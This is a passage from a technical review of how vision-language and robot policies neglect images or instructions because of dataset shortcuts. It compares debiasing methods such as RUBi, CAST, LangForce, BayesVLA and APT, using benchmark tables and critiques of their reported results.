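Other researchers left the data unchanged and used a question-only network to identify what the main model should not learn. In an early version by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, this network tried to predict the answer from the main model's representation of the question, while the main model learned to make it fail. The method raised one model's score on VQA-CP v2 from 39.7 to 41.2 per cent, but lowered its accuracy by more than ten points on questions with answers other than a number, yes or no.

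RUBi, by Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, changes how much the model learns from each example. During training, a question-only branch g produces a number between 0 and 1 for every possible answer, and these numbers multiply the main model's scores:

$$f_{\text{train}}(v,q) = f(v,q) \odot \sigma(g(q))$$

Here v is the image, q the question, f the main model and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means that each answer's score is multiplied by a number specific to that answer. The branch is also trained to answer questions by itself, so it learns that bananas are usually yellow.

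Suppose the photograph shows a yellow banana and the main model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8. The branch raises this to 0.94, so the penalty falls from 0.22 to 0.06 and the model learns little from the example. If the banana is green, the branch shifts probability towards the wrong answer and the penalty rises from 0.69 to 1.20. Unusual examples therefore have more influence on training. After training, Cadene and colleagues use the main model without the branch.

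| Question type on VQA-CP v2 | Standard training | RUBi |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 42.9% | 68.7% |
| Number | 12.8% | 20.3% |
| Other | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| All | 38.5% | 47.1% |

RUBi's overall result was the best at the time, though its accuracy on ordinary VQA v2 data fell by about two points. A much simpler method, which sampled questions so that every answer was equally common within each question type, reached 42.1 per cent. But RUBi did not improve accuracy on the "other" questions, which include questions about colours and objects. A model that had learned to make better use of images should have improved on these too.

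### Where the gains came from

Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, showed that a model could score well on VQA-CP without looking at the image. If the "yes" answers to a type of question go into the training set and the "no" answers into the test set, the answer that is rarer in training is correct in the test. They wrote a program that recognised a question's opening words and guessed at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training. It beat every published method in their comparison on yes-or-no questions (83.3 per cent) and number questions (49.3 per cent), but scored almost zero on all other questions.

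Most published methods relied, deliberately or inadvertently, on how the test was built, and many reversed the usual answers in this way. Common research practices also favored these methods. VQA-CP had no separate data for tuning, so many researchers tuned their methods on the test set. Most also checked performance under ordinary conditions by retraining the model on VQA v2, where the answers are more balanced and reversing them does less damage.

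Teney and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simple method of their own, which paired questions with the wrong photographs and penalised the model if it still gave the right answer. With the setting that scored best on the test, the method raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 38.8 to 55.4 per cent, higher than any published method in their comparison. But the same model's accuracy on questions held back from the training data fell from 64.7 to 54.2 per cent. Retraining it on VQA v2 would have shown a loss of less than three points.

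A weaker penalty improved the score on "other" questions by two points on the test, but lowered the score on the held-back questions by about two points. The paper says this may be a real improvement, and recommends judging methods on "other" questions and testing the same trained model on both the test and the held-back questions.

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) examined two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to base its answers on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. Both had improved scores on VQA-CP by eight to ten points. To check whether these gains depended on the relevant parts, the researchers gave the methods the wrong parts instead.

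| Image regions the model learned to rely on | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Regions people considered relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Regions people considered irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The model without either method scored 40.1 per cent, and the differences within each column were not statistically significant. The gains therefore did not depend on directing the model to the relevant image regions. Shrestha and colleagues attribute them to regularisation, meaning that the extra objective interfered with learning the training data's answer frequencies. Accuracy on the training set fell by at least eight points. They then penalised the model for giving any answer, right or wrong, on a fixed one per cent of the training data. This method used no information about image regions, and the model scored 48.9 per cent.

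Using relevant regions did make the models somewhat better at attending to the right places, but only 30 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 20 per cent of SCR's relied most on one of the three most relevant regions. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) partly defend these methods, which assume that the model's image features contain the information needed to answer. That assumption is often false, and in experiments that corrected for this, the methods could be much more effective. Directing a model to relevant regions may therefore be a sound idea, even though the original gains were not evidence for it.

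A robot policy could pass a test with the same trick. Suppose a robot has always moved the bowl in a scene that also contains a ramekin, and every test instruction is to move the ramekin. A policy that had only learned to avoid the usual object would pass. Including the original instruction in the test or adding a third object to the scene would expose this policy.

### Language priors in 2025 and 2026

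Current vision-language models are far more capable, but on many benchmarks they can still answer questions without the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, on six widely used benchmarks. With the images removed and no warning that they were missing, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on average. They often described the missing images in confident detail. GPT-5.1 did noticeably worse when told that there was no image and asked to guess.

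These percentages overstate how much a model can answer from the text alone, because they include lucky guesses. On questions with four choices, a model that scores 75 per cent with images would still get a third of that score by guessing at random. The paper's other result is harder to explain by luck. A small text-only model trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark beat the leading multimodal models on unseen questions and outscored radiologists by more than ten per cent on average.

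*MMGist* (2026) measured text-only accuracy of 66.7 per cent on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2 per cent on MMMU, which tests expert knowledge. It attributes these scores to wording that reveals the answer and to questions that need only general knowledge. Better questions can avoid both problems. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models scored below ten per cent without images on every version of the questions in the paper's own benchmark.

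As with vision-only robot policies, a high score without images does not show that a model ignores the image when it has one. Testing the model on images that contradict its prior knowledge is more informative. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a third leg to a bird or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly but averaged 17 per cent accuracy when counting in the edited ones. About 76 per cent of their answers about the edited pictures matched what prior knowledge would suggest.

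These models were using the picture, since they had to recognise a bird before they could recall that birds have two legs. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, which also suggests that visual cues were triggering the remembered answer. A robot policy behaves similarly when it recognises a scene and carries out the task it remembers from there. *CounterCount* (2026) studies the same conflict and traces it to knowledge that vision-language models inherit from their language models. Most VLAs start from vision-language models, but this inheritance does not explain why VLAs neglect instructions, because a prior from text would favour words over images.

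### Agents that have to move

Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) found both kinds of neglect in simulated agents that move through buildings. In *Shifting the Baseline*, they took published models for several tasks and replaced the language or the images with zeros. In Room-to-Room, the agent follows a written route through a scanned house. In THOR-Nav, it approaches a fridge, a microwave or a bin in a kitchen. In embodied question answering (EQA), it walks through a house to find an object and answers a question about it. In IQUAD, it also answers questions about rooms, but the rooms are randomised to make the answers hard to guess.

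| Test | Full model | Without language | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room-to-Room, new houses: success | 19.6% | 16.6% | 22.1% |
| THOR-Nav, familiar rooms: success | 77.7% | 35.6% | 4.0% |
| EQA: final distance from the object | 4.17 m | 4.11 m | 4.64 m |
| EQA: correct answers | 64.0% | 44.2% | 48.8% |
| IQUAD, new rooms: correct answers | 88.3% | 43.5% | 41.7% |

The EQA walking result is the closest precedent for a robot that ignores its instructions. The agent ended up as close to the object without the question as with it, so the question did not help it navigate. In THOR-Nav, by contrast, the agent without language succeeded about a third of the time, as expected when any of three targets might be requested in the same room. IQUAD's randomisation also worked, since a model given only one of the two inputs did little better than always giving the most common answer.

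The Room-to-Room agent did better without images than with them when it was trained only on the steps of correct routes, as in behavioural cloning. When it trained on the consequences of its own choices instead, the full model succeeded in 21.8 per cent of trials in new houses, compared with 13.9 per cent for the version without images. Thomason and colleagues recommend testing every new model both without language and without images, since researchers often removed only one.

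Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA*, answered EQA's questions from the text alone. Their simplest method gave each question its most common answer in the training data and was right 48.5 per cent of the time. This worked because all but six of the 933 test questions also occurred in training. The best navigating agent scored 53.6 per cent when it started ten steps from the object, but only 44.3 per cent from 50 steps away. In a later comparison, *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), a question-only method still had the best answer accuracy, though its navigation was no better than random.

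### How far the comparison with robots goes

VQA models neglected the image because the question often predicted the answer. Robot policies can neglect the instruction for a similar reason, since the image often predicts the task. The neglected input differs between the two cases, which is evidence against a general bias in networks toward either images or language. Embodied question answering (EQA) showed both patterns, since images alone were more useful than language alone for navigation but less useful for answering.

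A VQA model can answer "yellow" without using the image, so weakening its reliance on the question removes a shortcut and makes it rely on the image instead. A robot, however, always needs the image, for example to locate a drawer handle and grasp it. Weakening its reliance on the image could also make it worse at controlling its arm, so LangForce and other methods that adapt this idea to robots need tests of ordinary performance as well as of instruction following.

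Contrasting examples are also much easier to collect for VQA. Goyal and colleagues collected about 479,000 second photographs, all of which already existed. Writing a second instruction for a robot scene takes seconds, but someone then has to perform the task. At DROID's average of about 17 seconds per demonstration, 479,000 new ones would take some 2,200 hours to record, not counting the time to reset the scene. Editing images, as Xing and colleagues did, takes less work, but it reuses recorded movements and cannot supply new ones. Testing also takes less work, because a contrary instruction requires only a way to judge what the robot does, not a new demonstration.

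A VQA model also gives one answer, while a robot takes dozens of actions, and the instruction may matter for only the first few. A method like RUBi would give more weight to moments that a vision-only policy predicts badly. Those would include the moments when the operator committed to a task and any when the operator hesitated or moved oddly, so some of the extra weight would go to noise. A robot's early mistakes also affect what it sees next, whereas a VQA model's wrong answer about one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. A robot version of the paired test therefore has to let the policy act under each instruction instead of only predicting recorded actions.

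## Adding labels and changing the training objective for existing data

Recording new demonstrations with several tasks in each scene is expensive, so researchers have also tried to address the problem with existing datasets. CAST adds invented instructions and matching movements. LangForce, BayesVLA and APT leave the recordings as they are and change what the network learns from them, or the order in which it learns.

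### Inventing another task for a recorded scene

A counterfactual label describes an action the robot could have taken in a recorded scene but did not, such as "put the corn on the plate" when the recording shows corn going into a pot. Unlike the hindsight labels that DIAL and NILS produce, it must be paired with a new movement, because the recorded one does not match it.

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, generate both the instruction and the movement:

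1. They divide each recording into short segments and give each segment a simple command. For a wheeled robot, a program chooses commands such as "turn left" or "go forward" from the robot's recorded path. For BridgeData V2, they used existing labels for steps such as "pick up the corn".
2. They treat the boundaries between segments as decision points, where the robot could have done something else.
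3. At each decision point, the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the camera image, the original instructions and the simple commands, and proposes other feasible instructions. Each new instruction also gets a simple command. For BridgeData V2, a separate model supplies it.
4. A simpler policy, trained only to carry out simple commands, generates a movement from the recorded image.
5. They add the image, the new instruction and the generated movement to the training data.

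The simpler policy is easier to train because "turn left" is paired with a left turn in every corridor, so the policy cannot infer the command from the image. This argument is weaker for BridgeData V2, where a command such as "pick up the corn" names an object that a policy could learn to guess from the scene.

Because the method creates no new images and the camera never recorded the robot approaching the plate, the generated movements have to be short, at eight steps for the wheeled robot and one for the arm. They teach a policy how to start the new task but not how to finish it. That may be enough if the policy can already do the rest, because the instruction matters most before the robot has started on a particular task.

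### A lower bound on the instruction's value

The earlier inequality set an upper limit on how much an instruction can help predict the action. Glossop and colleagues derive a lower limit. Let c be the simple command, and suppose that one can work out c from the action a. The action then reveals at least as much about the instruction ℓ as the command does:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \ge I(c;\ell \mid v) = H(c \mid v) - H(c \mid \ell, v)$$

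The information that the instruction adds to the image v is at least the uncertainty about the command given v, minus the uncertainty that remains once the instruction is known. New labels can raise this lower bound by pairing one image with several commands, as long as each instruction clearly identifies one of them.

In the drawer-only kitchen, the limit starts at zero. Suppose CAST adds three instructions that begin with reaching for the carrot, the spoon and the pot respectively, each as common as "open the drawer". The image then leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the command, and the instruction removes all of it, so the limit rises to 2 bits. If two of the new instructions both began with reaching for the carrot, the limit would be 1.5 bits.

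The bound depends on the simpler policy obeying its commands. If that policy opened the drawer whatever the command, all four instructions would be paired with the same movement and would be useless. The bound also ignores whether the labels are correct. Data that always paired the word "carrot" with a reach for the spoon would do as well as correctly labeled data. Glossop and colleagues call the link between their method and these quantities heuristic.

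Eleven people judged 440 labels from the navigation data. A label counted as correct only if it had the right objects, the right motion and the right relation between them. About 60 per cent of the hindsight labels and 70 per cent of the counterfactual ones passed. Many of the faulty counterfactuals would probably have led to a collision. The check covered only navigation, so it does not measure the accuracy of the 500,000 instructions generated for BridgeData V2.

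### Results with counterfactual labels

Glossop and colleagues trained one VLA on the original BridgeData V2 and another on the enlarged dataset, then tested both on a real robot arm. They ran each task ten times with only the relevant objects present and ten times with distractors.

| Task | Original data, no distractors | CAST, no distractors | Original data, distractors | CAST, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
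| Pick up the mushroom | 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Reach for the carrot | 8 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Pick up the frog | 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Put the mushroom in the pot | 8 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Put the mushroom on the cloth | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Put the mushroom on the plate | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| All six tasks | 32 | 35 | 19 | 32 |

Glossop and colleagues report that CAST doubled success with distractors and give its total as 35 of 60, but the six results add up to 32. Using the corrected total, success rose from 32 to 53 per cent. Without distractors the two policies did about equally well, so better handling of objects is unlikely to explain the gain. With distractors, the policy trained on the original data successfully placed the mushroom only when the plate was the destination. A policy that tended to choose the plate regardless of the instruction would produce this pattern, though they report that this policy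 often wavered between destinations.

The navigation test used 27 instructions in an office corridor, a kitchen area and a park, with five trials each. The VLA trained with CAST succeeded in 68 of 135 trials (50 per cent), compared with 23 (17 per cent) for one trained on hindsight labels alone. This 33-point gap is larger than the 27 points stated in the paper. The one odd exception was moving to the left or right of a pillar, where the policy without CAST succeeded in all ten trials and the policy with CAST succeeded in two. A policy that ignored instructions should not have succeeded on both sides.

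Two further comparisons suggest that the added examples matter more than the pretrained model that learns from them. A much smaller policy, built without a vision-language model, succeeded in 44 of 135 trials after training on the CAST data, nearly twice as many as the VLA trained without them. In the other comparison, a vision-language model chose simple commands during the test and the simpler policy carried them out. This succeeded in only 26 trials, although it apparently used an older version of Gemini.

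### What a new objective can add

For the kitchen where the demonstrations only involve drawers, CAST adds information from outside those demonstrations. Gemini can supply the fact that carrots can go into pots, and the simpler policy may have learned to reach for carrots in other kitchens. Changing the training objective alone adds no such information.

LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues propose, illustrates the problem. It aims to reward a policy for

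$$\log \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

which is how much better the action and image together explain the instruction than the image alone. If both probabilities match the data exactly, the average of this reward is I(a;ℓ | v), the conditional mutual information, which the recordings have already fixed. In the drawer-only kitchen it is zero, because the kitchen alone explains "open the drawer" perfectly well. Training could raise the reward there only by making one of the probabilities less accurate.

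Any real improvement must therefore have another source. The dataset may include some scenes with several tasks, and the new objective may make better use of them. Pretrained components may already be able to recognise or grasp a carrot. The objective may also act as regularisation, which stops the network from fitting incidental details of the training images. This can make instructions more useful even when every scene has one task, because a network that could not tell a thousand such kitchens apart would need the instruction to choose among their tasks.

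### LangForce

LangForce adds 64 learnable tokens to the vision-language model, and the action expert receives only the vectors at these tokens. Each token can draw only on what comes before it in the sequence. Training uses two branches: one places the new tokens before the instruction, so they depend on the image alone, and the other places them after it, so they can also use the instruction. Both branches learn to predict the recorded actions, but errors from the image-only branch update only the action expert, to avoid teaching the vision-language model a visual shortcut. After training, the robot uses only the branch that receives the instruction.

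The reward in the training code is only an approximation. It compares how well the model predicts the instruction's words with and without the blind branch's tokens, but training treats the score without them as a constant, which has no effect on the updates. The model is therefore rewarded for predicting the instruction from the image and from tokens that were themselves computed from the image, which differs from rewarding actions that reveal what the image does not.

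Lian and colleagues trained several versions on BridgeData V2 and Fractal and tested them in SimplerEnv.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Standard policy | 55.2% |
| Standard policy that also learns to predict the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| New tokens only | 57.5% |
| Both branches, no reward | 61.3% |
| Reward, but the blind branch does not learn actions | 63.3% |
| Full LangForce | 66.5% |

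More than half of the 11.3-point gain appears without the reward, which adds the other 5.2 points. Tripling the reward's weight reduces success to 61.6 per cent, about the same as with no reward. The size of the total gain is also uncertain. The standard policy's scores on the four tasks are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests 24 trials per task, far fewer than the 480 trials used for LangForce.

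In RoboCasa, LangForce raised average success from 47.8 to 52.6 per cent, but most of the gain came from tasks where the instruction had not seemed useful. Nearly two thirds of it came from 11 tasks that end with closing a door or drawer or start from a tray, and on average the vision-only policy had beaten the standard policy on those. LangForce made no difference on the four tasks that start from a plate, where the vision-only policy had fallen furthest behind the standard policy. On the tasks that start from a placemat, success rose from 38 to 48 per cent and the vision-only policy had reached 32.5 per cent, which is more consistent with LangForce working as intended.

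Lian and colleagues also measured each model's loss when predicting the instruction from the image in LIBERO's Goal suite. The loss was 9.47 nats per token for LangForce and 8.51 for the standard policy, and they interpreted the higher loss as a sign that LangForce preserves the proper uncertainty about the task. But a model that knew the suite's ten instructions and treated them as equally likely would have a loss of only ln 10, or 2.3 nats, for the whole sentence. Both models did far worse than this, so the comparison is weak evidence about their uncertainty over the task.

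Lian and colleagues' real-robot results are more persuasive. They recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, so the policy needed the instruction to determine which vegetable to move. LangForce put the requested vegetable in the basket in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the standard policy. This suggests that the method can help when the recordings already pair the same scene with different instructions. Lian and colleagues describe collecting more ambiguous scenes as the fundamental solution, and LangForce as a way to make better use of existing data.

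### BayesVLA

BayesVLA, the method in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, trains the two factors of Bayes' rule separately. One proposes actions that are feasible in the scene, and the other scores how well each fits the instruction. For grasping, the pretrained model AnyGrasp proposes grasps, and a small network picks one based on the instruction. For the movement after the grasp, a network first learns to generate trajectories from images alone. BayesVLA then freezes most of this network and adds layers that take the instruction as input. The two stages use different halves of the data, so that the second cannot succeed by repeating what the first memorised.

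The paper argues that the second stage has to use language because only language can reduce the loss further. But language can reduce the loss no more than it can in ordinary training, and in the drawer-only kitchen it still can't reduce it at all. Replacing the image with the first stage's visual features can sometimes make the instruction more informative, as the example of the indistinguishable kitchens shows, although the paper states that it never can.

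The experiments cover both data in which the scene determines the task and data in which it does not. In LIBERO's Object suite, where each scene has one task, BayesVLA succeeded in 10 per cent of trials when the instruction named a different object, compared with one per cent for π0.5. The paper attributes the low score to the limited language in the training data. In the paper's own simulated pick-and-place data, each scene has four objects and the target is chosen at random. There BayesVLA succeeded in 84 per cent of trials with familiar objects and 56 per cent with new ones, compared with 48 and 38 per cent for π0.5.

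Pretrained grasping explains much of that lead. Without the separate grasping phase, and AnyGrasp with it, BayesVLA did slightly worse than π0.5. Training in two stages had a smaller effect. A version that learned post-grasp movement in a single stage, with classifier-free guidance, matched BayesVLA on familiar objects and scored four points lower on new ones. With new containers, it scored 48 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for BayesVLA.

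The lead over π0.5 may also be smaller than it looks. *APT*, which shares several authors with the BayesVLA paper, reports 84 and 70 per cent for π0.5 on what it describes as the same two tests.

### APT

APT (action expert pretraining) is based on the idea that a randomly initialized action expert learns visual shortcuts, and that its errors then damage the vision-language model's language abilities. APT therefore first trains half of the action expert's layers on images and actions, with the vision-language model frozen and the instruction hidden. It then adds the other half, reveals the instruction and trains the whole action expert. The pretraining data includes DROID and three other large collections.

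*APT* tests this on the pick-and-place tasks by comparing four versions, with and without the first stage. In two of them, the vision-language model trains along with the action expert. In the other two, the action expert's errors do not update the vision-language model.

| Version | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, one stage | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% |
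| Protected, two stages | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% |
| Trained together, one stage | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Trained together, two stages | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

This is the cleanest ablation of the three methods. The first stage raised every score, by more than 20 points on average, whether or not the vision-language model was protected. But the one-stage versions already chose and moved the right object in about 90 per cent of trials with familiar objects and several available targets. They were clearly using the instruction, so pretraining mainly helped policies handle unfamiliar objects and containers, rather than stopping them from ignoring language. Two-stage training still helped without the large robot datasets, but success with new objects was much lower.

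*APT* also compares its method with LangForce on LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO that either moves the objects or names a different object in the same scene. These are averages over the four suites:

| Policy | Objects moved | Different object named |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| LangForce | 6.8% | 21.0% |
| APT, vision-language model protected | 20.0% | 18.0% |
| APT, trained together | 27.0% | 27.8% |

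LangForce did much better than π0.5 when the instruction changed and much worse when the layout changed. In the Spatial suite, it completed 48 per cent of the tasks that named a different object, although each layout had only one task in training. It must have learned to do this from other scenes or from pretraining. The table does not show how much LangForce's objective contributed, because it does not include the same model trained with the ordinary objective.

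The ablations suggest that the gains for BayesVLA and APT come mainly from pretrained knowledge, and that a large part of LangForce's gain comes from regularisation. A more decisive test would be similar to that of Shrestha and colleagues, who found that irrelevant image regions worked as well as relevant ones in visual question answering. Researchers could apply LangForce's reward to instructions shuffled among the demonstrations while still giving the policy the correct ones. If the gain persisted, it would have little to do with language.

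### LangForce in RoboFollow

Guo and colleagues trained LangForce and the corresponding standard policy on RoboFollow's 16 object-property tasks, which share one scene. LangForce did no better on any test.

| Measure | Standard policy | LangForce |
|---|---|---|
| Intent, trained instructions | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Intent, new layout | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Intent, recombined instruction | 31.1% | 18.6% |
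| Intent, both changed | 14.8% | 0% |
| Tasks completed, trained instructions | 65.6% | 35.0% |

They suggest that LangForce strengthens the statistical link between sentences and movements without teaching the policy what the words mean.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments tested different things. In their SimplerEnv experiments, Lian and colleagues trained on tens of thousands of real demonstrations and tested whether the policy could complete familiar kinds of task in images that looked different. Guo and colleagues used 800 simulated demonstrations and tested new layouts and new combinations of words. When one scene has 16 tasks, ordinary training already strongly pushes a policy to use the instruction, so a method designed to restore that pressure has less to add.

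This does not explain everything, because LangForce did help with four vegetables in one scene. But in that test the policy had already trained on about 255,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, and the instructions were ones it had trained on. LangForce may also have had trouble controlling the arm in RoboFollow. On trained instructions, it chose the right target about as often as the standard policy but completed far fewer tasks, so settings that worked for SimplerEnv may not have suited the smaller dataset.
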